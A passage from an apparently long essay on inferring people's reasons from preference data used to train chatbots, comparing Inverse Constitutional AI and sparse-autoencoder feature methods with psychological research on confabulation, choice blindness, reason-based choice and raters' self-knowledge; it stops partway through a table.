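Clifford and colleagues provide an example. They ran the algorithm on PRISM twice, once with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and once with GPT-4o mini, and allowed thirty principles each time. The constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the choices on 400 unseen pairs, a difference of about one pair. Yet their leading principles had little in common:

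| From DeepSeek v3.1 Chat | From GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|
| Expresses understanding of the user's concern | Invites further elaboration |
| Focuses on interpersonal relationships | Includes practical advice on cash flow |
| Fully embodies a character's traits | Avoids mentioning earlier recipe failures |
| Includes personal fulfilment as a goal | Suggests regular maintenance |

The example shows that such cases occur but not how common they are, because Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs for their close scores. A good score is also weak evidence for any particular principle. Few conversations involve cash flow or recipes, for example, so the principles about them can account for only a few of the choices.

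As with the reward functions that Skalse and colleagues studied, a developer who only needs labels for more pairs of the same kind could use either constitution, but the two describe PRISM's participants as caring about different things.

Findeis and colleagues say that their constitutions "cannot claim to reconstruct an individual's true reasoning process". They are particularly worried about using constitutions to explain the preferences of demographic groups, because a malicious person could choose whichever one suits a prejudice. Their software shows a warning every time it generates a constitution.

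They still think the method can reveal problems in a dataset. If a bad rule fits the choices, a reward model may learn it, whether or not any rater followed it. To look for such rules, they generated 400 candidates from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. A rule favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the AlpacaEval choices it applied to, and 72% in PRISM. A rule favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 57% in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. The second result looks like the length bias that Lambert lists among the known problems of RLHF.

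### Attempts to improve the principles

Several researchers have changed how the method proposes or selects principles. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many principles were too specific to the pair they came from. Its improved version of the method keeps the principle nearest the centre of each group instead of a random one. Clifford and colleagues discard weak principles early and have a language model rewrite mediocre ones after it sees where they succeeded and failed. The resulting principles were broader and somewhat more accurate, but the average share of unseen choices they reproduced rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

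Timothy Kostolansky, who independently introduced a method with the same name in 2024, grouped the comparisons first and then generated principles for each group. Findeis and colleagues doubt that more emphasis on grouping would produce representative principles. The groups may reflect topics rather than the raters' reasons, because comparisons between recipes, for example, resemble one another whatever the raters cared about.

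A single guess per choice can also miss the real reason. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) therefore has several model-generated personas debate each comparison, and derives principles from their competing rationales. On two collections of preferences about creative work, this predicted choices better on average than simpler methods, and language models preferred the resulting constitutions. Debate makes the real reason more likely to be among the candidates, but it cannot show which one it is. The constitutions' appeal to readers doesn't help much in identifying it either. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people who rated principles one at a time had no significant preference between those from Inverse Constitutional AI and others grounded in people's reasons.

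### Sparse autoencoders and What's In My Human Feedback

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for differences that recur across many pairs of answers, then check which of those differences correlate with an answer being chosen. They do not ask a language model to guess why people made their choices.

They start with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the answers differ, but people can't interpret these numbers directly.

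A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that translates such a list into a few recurring patterns. One half, the encoder, converts the 1,536 numbers into a much shorter list of "features", most of which are zero. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features. Training adjusts both halves until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Movva and colleagues use 32 features, of which about four are active (not zero) for a typical pair. Roughly,

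$$e_A - e_B \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_{32} d_{32}$$

where *e_A* and *e_B* are the embeddings of the two answers, each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *z* is the strength of that pattern in this pair. A positive *z* means that answer A shows the pattern more, and a negative *z* means that answer B does.

The limit on active features makes the patterns readable. Someone who had to describe the difference between any two flats with about four words, from a vocabulary of 32 that they could pick themselves, would choose words that are useful for many pairs, such as "quieter". Similarly, one feature might capture the difference between bullet points and paragraphs.

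The whole method has three steps:

1. **Find the features.** The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the pairs in a dataset, without using the choices.
2. **Name them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
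3. **Relate them to the choices.** For each feature, the researchers estimate how the chance of choosing an answer changes with the feature's strength, holding the difference in length constant.

The third step uses a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *ℓ* is the difference in word count, and *β_j* measures how strongly feature *j* is associated with being chosen. The descriptions of the features are only approximate, with an average correlation of 0.33 between features and descriptions. Movva and colleagues advise users to treat a description as a starting point and look at the pairs themselves.

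### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. If the two answers in every pair reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, the choices cannot reveal which values people prefer. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs measurable preferences. Those that also predict the choices are expressed preferences.

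Raters for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model was asked for four answers with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment. Someone who studied only PRISM might conclude that people care more about tone than content, when the raters had few differences in content to choose between. Developers can check how the answers differ before they pay anyone to compare them.

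Expressed preferences varied widely between datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, which raters in some other datasets disliked.

In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. For example, one person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. The raters were probably objecting to irrelevance rather than to environmentalism, especially as 75% of them described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left. The feature was about the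 environment because that was how the answers differed. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise environmental advice even when someone asks for it.

Movva and colleagues note that they cannot be sure any feature influenced the raters, and that a model can learn a feature even if it did not influence them. They confirmed that a feature can affect models by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a set of safety questions, up from 8.9% before the correction. Random guessing would score 25%. The features can therefore help correct a model even if they are not the raters' reasons.

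### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues measured predictive power by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives answer A a better chance in a pair where the person chose A than in a pair where the person chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, the readable features scored 0.672, while a reward model whose workings nobody can read scored 0.766.

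The features did almost as well as the reward model on LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but much worse on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), a collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harm. Some of what the features miss may depend on the question, since the method uses only the answers. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is right.

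The features also describe a dataset as a whole, so they can hide differences between people. On average, Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

The number of criteria depends partly on how many features the analyst chooses. Community Alignment yielded 24 distinct criteria with 32 features and 72 with 128. Across the datasets, using more features did not improve prediction. A list of 24 criteria and a list of 72 can therefore predict choices almost equally well, which is another form of the Rashomon effect.

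Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking ten criteria from each method for each of five datasets. Of their own 50 criteria, 43 significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of the other method's. When they put both sets into one model, 34 and 21 remained significant, so each method had found patterns that the other missed. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena, but its criteria did better on a dataset about safety.

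### A comparison with the raters' own explanations

Some of the raters in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer. The method never used these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could compare them with its features. For 5,000 random pairs, they asked GPT-5 whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features active in that pair. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

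Every feature matched at least 32 explanations, and one matched 866. In one successful case, a person chose a cycling tour route because the list format was easier to read, and the strongest feature was about lists. In one failure, a person praised the outline of a short film as the most structured, but the strongest feature was about time management.

With 5,000 explanations, a gap of 27 points is far too large to be due to chance. It shows that the features often correspond to things people notice and mention, which no measure of prediction could have shown. But it is much weaker evidence that the method found the reasons for people's choices.

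One problem is that a match doesn't have to get the direction of the preference right. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) printed their instructions for GPT-5 in an earlier version of the paper, and these include "Directionality does not matter, only relevance." If the feature is "does not discuss AI" and the person writes that they really liked the discussion of AI, this counts as a match. GPT-5 was also instructed to reject loose matches, but a method could still get the direction of every preference wrong and score 60.4%.

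The test doesn't use the choices. The autoencoder learned its features from the answers alone, and the features active in a pair are the main ways its two answers differ. People who explain a choice between two answers will naturally mention differences between them. If someone picked an answer because it came first on the screen, and noticed that it has a list only when asked for a reason, their explanation would match too. The comparison therefore tests the list of measurable preferences, but doesn't show whether the expressed preferences are anyone's reasons.

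The 33.3% for inactive features also needs explaining. If matches for different features were independent, the two totals would correspond to matches for about 21% of active features and 10% of inactive ones. Some inactive features probably match because they are so general. For example, one feature is about concrete, practical suggestions, and many people will say that an answer was practical. People may also mention frequently active features more often in any explanation, which would account for some of the gap between active and inactive features. Pairing the same active features with explanations of other choices would show how much.

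GPT-5 both wrote the descriptions of the features and decided whether they matched people's remarks. It may match its own wording to a remark more readily than a human reader would, although this should affect active and inactive features alike. Having people judge a sample of the matches would test its decisions.

The 40% of explanations without a match are just as hard to interpret. The features may have missed what mattered, the explanation may have been too short or vague, or the person may have been wrong about their own reasons. Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson on the last possibility and were surprised that so many explanations matched. A stricter comparison would require the feature to affect the choice in the direction the person described and to predict that person's other choices.

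## The view that people make up their reasons afterwards

Psychological research has long suggested that people often don't know why they chose something, which is why Movva and colleagues had expected fewer matches. Someone explaining a choice may sincerely give a plausible reason that played no part in it, which psychologists call confabulation. If confabulation is common, an analyst whose results match what people say might have found only what people in general believe about why they choose things.

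### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

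In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had memorised "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Almost none of them gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. But about half of the students who gave the expected answer would probably have done so without the cue, so their reasons may have been correct, and the experiment can't show which students were wrong.

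People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people make these mistakes because they answer from general theories about causes. Most people believe, for example, that noise can spoil a film and that the position of stockings on a table doesn't affect their quality. If so, people's answers should be right when the true cause is plausible, and someone who was never in the experiment should be able to guess the causes equally well.

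Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women made four judgements about the applicant and said how much each detail had affected each one. Observers who hadn't read the file estimated the same effects from a short description. The table gives the correlations across the five details.

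| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers' reports were accurate only for intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should matter, and the observers' guesses were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that accurate reports are evidence of self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than observers' guesses. The comparison by Movva and colleagues didn't include this check, which would require people other than the rater to read the same two answers, learn which one the rater had picked and guess why.

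The correlations are imprecise because each rests on only five details. By the usual calculation, a correlation of 0.11 across five points is compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to 0.90. The true effects are also group averages, because each woman read only one version of the file. If the spilled coffee put off one reader and charmed another, both could report its effect on them correctly even though the average effect was zero. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately and found that self-reports were much more accurate.

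Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other problems. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would affect the participants were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also wrote that their studies did not rule out accurate reports of mental processes, for example from people who had been trained or were interrupted in the middle of a decision.

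The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks made a more basic objection in a 2014 review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They argued that to test awareness fairly, researchers have to ask about the immediate cause of a decision. A shopper may examine the stockings from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. If all the pairs are the same, she will tend to choose one on the right, but the immediate cause of her choice is the comparison, which she may well be able to describe. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of "shopping around" might explain the result. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study misidentify what people should be able to report through introspection.

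This objection can explain why shoppers denied that position mattered. It doesn't justify a shopper's claim that her pair had a finer weave, because all four pairs had the same weave. At most, the pair she handled last may have seemed finer to her, in which case she reported her impression correctly but was wrong about the stockings.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. They had developed a method that could show an individual giving a false reason, which the earlier studies of group averages could not.

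In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. They were no better at noticing the swap when the two faces looked very different.

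Independent raters also found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons participants gave for real choices and for swapped ones. Some of the reasons for swapped choices mentioned features that only the unchosen face had. For instance, someone who had picked a blonde woman might explain the choice by saying he liked dark hair, which can't have been why he picked her. Other reasons could only have been about the original choice, such as when someone praised a woman's smile while looking at a photograph of a solemn woman.

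The similarity between explanations of real and swapped choices is weak evidence that people make up both, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise and call a radical reading. Someone holding a photograph they seem to have just chosen has good grounds to trust it over their memory of a quick decision, since people almost never need to guard against a secret swap. They might make up reasons in this unusual situation and still accurately report their reasons for real choices. The experiment does show that a confident, detailed explanation can be false, so researchers who check their results against people's explanations can't tell which ones are reliable by how convincing they sound.

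### Defending and analysing a judgement

In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, using two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it and keep it secret. Most of the students said this was wrong, and an interviewer then challenged their reasons. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. Students often gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some admitted that they couldn't explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. In his view, most moral judgements come from rapid intuition, and people reason mainly to justify a judgement they have already made.

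But people can fail to defend a reason that did produce their judgement. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people did not believe the statement in the story that the siblings would come to no harm. Those people may have judged the incest wrong because they expected harm, even though the interviewer had ruled it out. Others may think that incest is wrong in itself and have no further reason to give.

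Asking people for their reasons can also change their judgements. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered unrelated questions. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.11 for the students who wrote down reasons and 0.55 for the others. Wilson and Schooler suggested that the students who gave reasons focused on qualities that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to match.

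The experts' ranking is a debatable standard, since a student who disagrees with a trained taster hasn't necessarily made a mistake about what they like. A later study by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by letting students take a poster home. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. For an analyst, the main problem is that thinking about reasons changed the ratings, whether or not it made them worse. If a company asks raters to write down their reasons before they choose between two answers, the raters may choose differently, and their reasons may explain only the new choices.

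### Choosing by finding reasons

In the experiments on stockings and faces, people gave their reasons after they had chosen. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-Based Choice*, proposed that reasons often come before the choice. When people find a choice difficult, they look for reasons to resolve the conflict and justify the decision to themselves and others.

Simonson (1989), one of the three, had already used this idea in *Choice Based on Reasons* to explain why an extra option can affect a choice between two others. According to the paper, people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option with the best available reasons. Suppose the woman can't decide between a large noisy flat and a small quiet one, and the agent shows her a third that is slightly smaller and slightly noisier than the large one. She won't take the third flat, but it gives her a reason to take the large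 one, which is better in both respects. Simonson found that such effects tended to be stronger when people expected to have to justify their decisions.

The wording of a question can also determine which reasons people look for. In a problem that Eldar Shafir published in 1993, participants imagined serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of a child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, a lot of work-related travel and an extremely active social life. Some participants decided which parent to award custody to, and others decided which parent to deny custody.

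Both questions ask for the same decision. If people simply ranked the parents, everyone who would award custody to B would deny it to A, so B's share of the awards and B's share of the denials would add up to 100%. Instead, 64% awarded custody to B and 55% denied it to B, a total of 119%. Shafir's explanation is that people look for strengths when they award custody and for weaknesses when they deny it, and B has more of both.

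Under the Bradley-Terry model, the awards imply that B's score is 0.58 points higher than A's, while the denials imply that it is 0.20 points lower. On average B leads by 0.19, and the wording of the question shifts this lead up or down by 0.39. The wording therefore has about twice as much effect as the difference between the parents.

Two later projects that used the original wording did not consistently reproduce this result. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, argue that the descriptions no longer meant the same thing to participants. They asked people to rate each description from −5 to 5 and found that parent A, whom the original pilot participants had considered neutral, now seemed quite attractive. "Relatively stable social life", for instance, scored 2.62. They then wrote two new versions with suitable ratings and registered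 their plans in advance.

| Version | Award custody to B | Deny custody to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| First new version | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Second new version | 67% | 52% | 119% |

Another possible explanation is that people find it harder to say whom they would deny, and some answer at random. This would also push the total above 100%, but it couldn't raise B's share of the denials above 50%. Allowing for sampling error, that share is clearly above 50% only in the first new version, so that version is the best evidence in the table that the same parent can be most people's choice for both.

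Reasons can also depend on what a person knows. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but for $5 they could extend it by a day. Some students were told that they had passed and others that they had failed. The rest would not find out until after the offer expired, unless they paid to extend it.

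| Exam result | Buy | Don't buy | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Under the sure-thing principle, an axiom of standard decision theory, anyone who would buy the holiday whether they passed or failed must also buy it before they know the result. The table alone doesn't prove that the students broke this rule, because some may have wanted the holiday only if they passed and others only if they failed, and both groups would have had a good reason to wait. Tversky and Shafir checked this by asking another group what they would do in each case. About two-thirds gave the same answer for both results, so at most a third had a reason to pay for the information, yet 61% of the first group had chosen to wait.

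Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that students who pass can go to Hawaii to celebrate and students who fail can go to cheer themselves up, but those who don't know the result have neither reason yet. They also report that people follow the sure-thing principle once they see what they would prefer in each case. The effect appeared again when the holiday problem was repeated, but not in a similar problem about gambling. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports an effect size of 0.30 for the repeated holiday problem, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 in the original.

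These students aren't making up their reasons afterwards. If a student who passed says she bought the holiday to celebrate, she may be exactly right, because that reason produced the choice. But her reason is a poor guide to what she would have done if she had failed. An analyst might use it to predict that she would have stayed at home, when in fact she would have found another reason to go. The usual test of whether a reason produced a choice can also mislead here, because if we change the exam result and she still buys the holiday, it looks as though celebrating never mattered.

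Dietrich and List's theory can describe both problems, because it lets the situation determine which properties motivate someone. "Being asked whom to deny" could be one feature of the situation, and "not knowing the exam result" another. An analyst could then recover the reasons by varying the question as well as the options. But an analyst who believed that people simply rank the parents would not have thought to include the difference between awarding and denying custody.

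### When an invented reason becomes a real one

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that making up reasons afterwards can be useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social custom, which may have developed for good reasons that nobody remembers. When people work out what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they can use some of the wisdom in those habits, instincts and customs the next time they have to think something through.

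This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the person is both the analyst and the agent. The same ambiguity arises, because a habit is consistent with many goals. Suppose the woman has always lived in quiet flats because her parents found them for her, and she concludes that she must value quiet. She may be wrong about why she lived in them. But if she now starts looking for quiet flats, her stated reason has begun to guide her choices, and it explains her next choice better than her past ones.

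Experiments on choice blindness provide some evidence for this. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites studies in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and secretly reversing their political answers changed how they intended to vote. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants answered questions about political issues, and the experimenters reversed some of their answers. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. A week later, both groups' opinions had moved towards the false answers, but considerably more in the group that had given arguments.

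People can also talk themselves out of a preference. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they had apparently made the wrong movement to reach it. Rejecting the face also changed their later preferences.

An explanation can therefore be false about one choice and still help to predict the next. Asking for explanations partway through a series of choices may also change the later choices.

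### People who rate AI answers

Wu tried the choice blindness experiment on the kind of task that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, a new page displayed the answer they had selected and asked why it was better. On four of the twenty trials, the page instead displayed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

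Wu also used language models to judge which answer each explanation was about, and checked their classifications by hand.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said this was the wrong answer | 9.0% |
| Details of the answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 35.5% |

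Wu describes 91% of the swaps as undetected, but the table suggests that a far smaller share of the explanations were invented. Of the participants who didn't object but mentioned specific details, 62% mentioned details of the answer they had really chosen, which was no longer on the screen. Nine people didn't object during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of them may have noticed at the time and decided not to complain.

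The experiment is also more informative about explanations than about choices. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work, so the recorded choice is the one the rater made. But researchers who ask for a written reason afterwards, as in Community Alignment for some choices, could receive explanations like the one about Lucifer and be unable to recognise them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question the choices and ratings themselves. They argue that some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever happens to stand out, much as Shafir, Simonson and Tversky described. A third group responds to flaws in the task, and only a fourth expresses a settled preference.

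Ghafouri and colleagues tested how stable ratings are by finding pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful requests to AI systems are, 36% did.

Forty-four of the PRISM cases involved exactly the same question and answer. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real opinion, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as flaws in the measurement and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in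 general, because the researchers selected cases in which the rating changed.

Their analysis of PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In about 71% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, someone rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0. The first request mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximising power output, so this person may have thought that the second had a legitimate purpose. It is hard to tell whether a rater like this was distracted by the wording or read it more closely than the researchers did.

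The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters may therefore also remove people who sincerely think that some of the requests are harmless.

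A change of mind also doesn't prove that someone had no preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person who prefers answer A by 1.1 points chooses it 75% of the time. If they face the same choice twice, they will pick different answers 37.5% of the time, even though their preference hasn't changed. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train a model on weak preferences of this kind. They also think raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about questions of values, where a model of random error may treat a choice with no opinion behind it as a weak preference.

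Consistency doesn't guarantee that a rating means what the developer thinks it means, either. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass a test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by comparing groups of raters statistically and by interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

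## Stated and inferred reasons measured side by side

Interviewing raters about how they understood a question is useful only if they can describe how they chose. The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs show that people sometimes can't, but those experiments were designed to expose mistakes. Other researchers have studied more ordinary decisions by asking people to make a series of choices and then say what mattered. The researchers fit a model to the choices and compare its weights with people's answers.

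### One hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind, with 1,144 people in the final samples. In two of them, participants chose between homes to rent. In a third they chose between real films, and afterwards had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. A table described each pair by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before answering. After 100 choices, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

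- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
- noting which home was better on an attribute, but not by how much.

Someone who uses none of these shortcuts takes a weighted sum of the attributes. Because some of the shortcuts can be combined, there are six possible methods. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and judged that person's report against the results. Their main measure was the correlation between a person's nine reported weights and nine fitted weights.

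| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the right method (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect score by naming it. The second row of correlations shows that this raised the averages only slightly. The third row addresses the concern that people score well just by knowing which attributes they ignored.

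Participants knew less about their method than about their weights. Even for films, more than half failed to name the method that best fitted their choices. Some of these errors may come from the analysis, which did not always identify the right shortcuts even for simulated choosers whose methods the researchers knew.

Morris and colleagues also described the housing task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. Their average forecast for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. The same experts forecast that 36% of participants would name the right method, which was almost exactly correct.

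### Whether an observer could do as well

The last two experiments used Nisbett and Wilson's test, which compares people's reports with observers' guesses. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then answered the same questions on that person's behalf. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not been offered.

The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who made the choices. Those people were also 24–35% more likely to name the right method. This was a harder test than the one in the study of job applicants, where observers saw only a short description of the file.

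The observers still did well, so people could achieve much of this accuracy without introspection, by remembering what they had picked and working out what it implied. Morris and colleagues think introspection probably accounts for the rest. Prior self-knowledge might also contribute, since a participant might have known for years that she hates small homes, which no observer could know. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not give more accurate reports, and observers who resembled the participant demographically did no better than other observers. These results weaken that explanation without ruling it out. An analyst who only wants to know how much size counted can use an accurate report whatever the source of its accuracy.

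### What the design made easy

The table listed every attribute that the experimenters varied, and the questionnaire used the same names. The shoppers who examined stockings had no such list, and nobody would have thought to include "position on the table" in one. Because the experimenters made up the homes, they could also vary the attributes separately and avoid the problem with the first four pairs of flats, where size and quiet always went together.

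The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report it. A hundred similar choices in a row also give people time to settle on a rule and notice that they are using it. Morris and colleagues accept that their task may have encouraged simple strategies that are easy to report, but point out that repetition could also have the opposite effect by turning the choices into a habit.

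The film results may give some idea of what happens under less helpful conditions. The experimenters could decide which films to pair but not how viewers had rated them, and a film with a good plot probably tends to have good dialogue too. Such overlap would make the fitted weights less certain and the participants' task harder. People may also know less about how they choose films. Fewer people decided on one attribute when choosing films, but this does not explain the lower correlation, because the gap between homes and films is just as wide when those people are excluded.

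Treating fitted weights as the truth can mislead because the models hold each person's weights constant and leave out interactions between attributes. They would misdescribe someone who accepts a small home only if the kitchen is good. Morris and colleagues argue that such errors add noise, so people's real accuracy is probably higher than measured. That seems right for random errors, but a person's report and the fitted weight can also agree while both are incomplete. If a participant chose large kitchens because she imagined family dinners in them, both would identify the kitchen as a reason but leave out the dinners.

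### Why other studies found less self-knowledge

Around 1970, Paul Slovic and other psychologists began comparing the weights people reported with weights estimated by regression. Many of these studies found less self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues attributed this partly to the assumption that everyone uses a weighted sum, which only 40% of their own participants did. For example, if someone notices only which home is larger and reports this accurately, an analyst who fits a weighted sum of exact sizes will get the wrong weights and conclude that the person was mistaken. The early studies also relied mostly on small groups of students.

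In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) introduced a method called Knowledge of Weights. They suspected that the long series of choices in the early studies had tired people out and pushed them towards simple rules, so they asked for only fourteen choices, each between three options with six attributes. Participants then divided 100% between the attributes to show how much each had influenced them. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.54 for homes in the first study, between 0.48 and 0.51 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners in the second, and 0.39 for songs in the third.

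These figures look much worse than 0.80, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues took one person at a time and asked whether the attributes she rated highly were the ones with high fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the people who gave it a higher rating than others did also had higher fitted weights. An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be:

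| | Ann, fitted | Ann, reported | Ben, fitted | Ben, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
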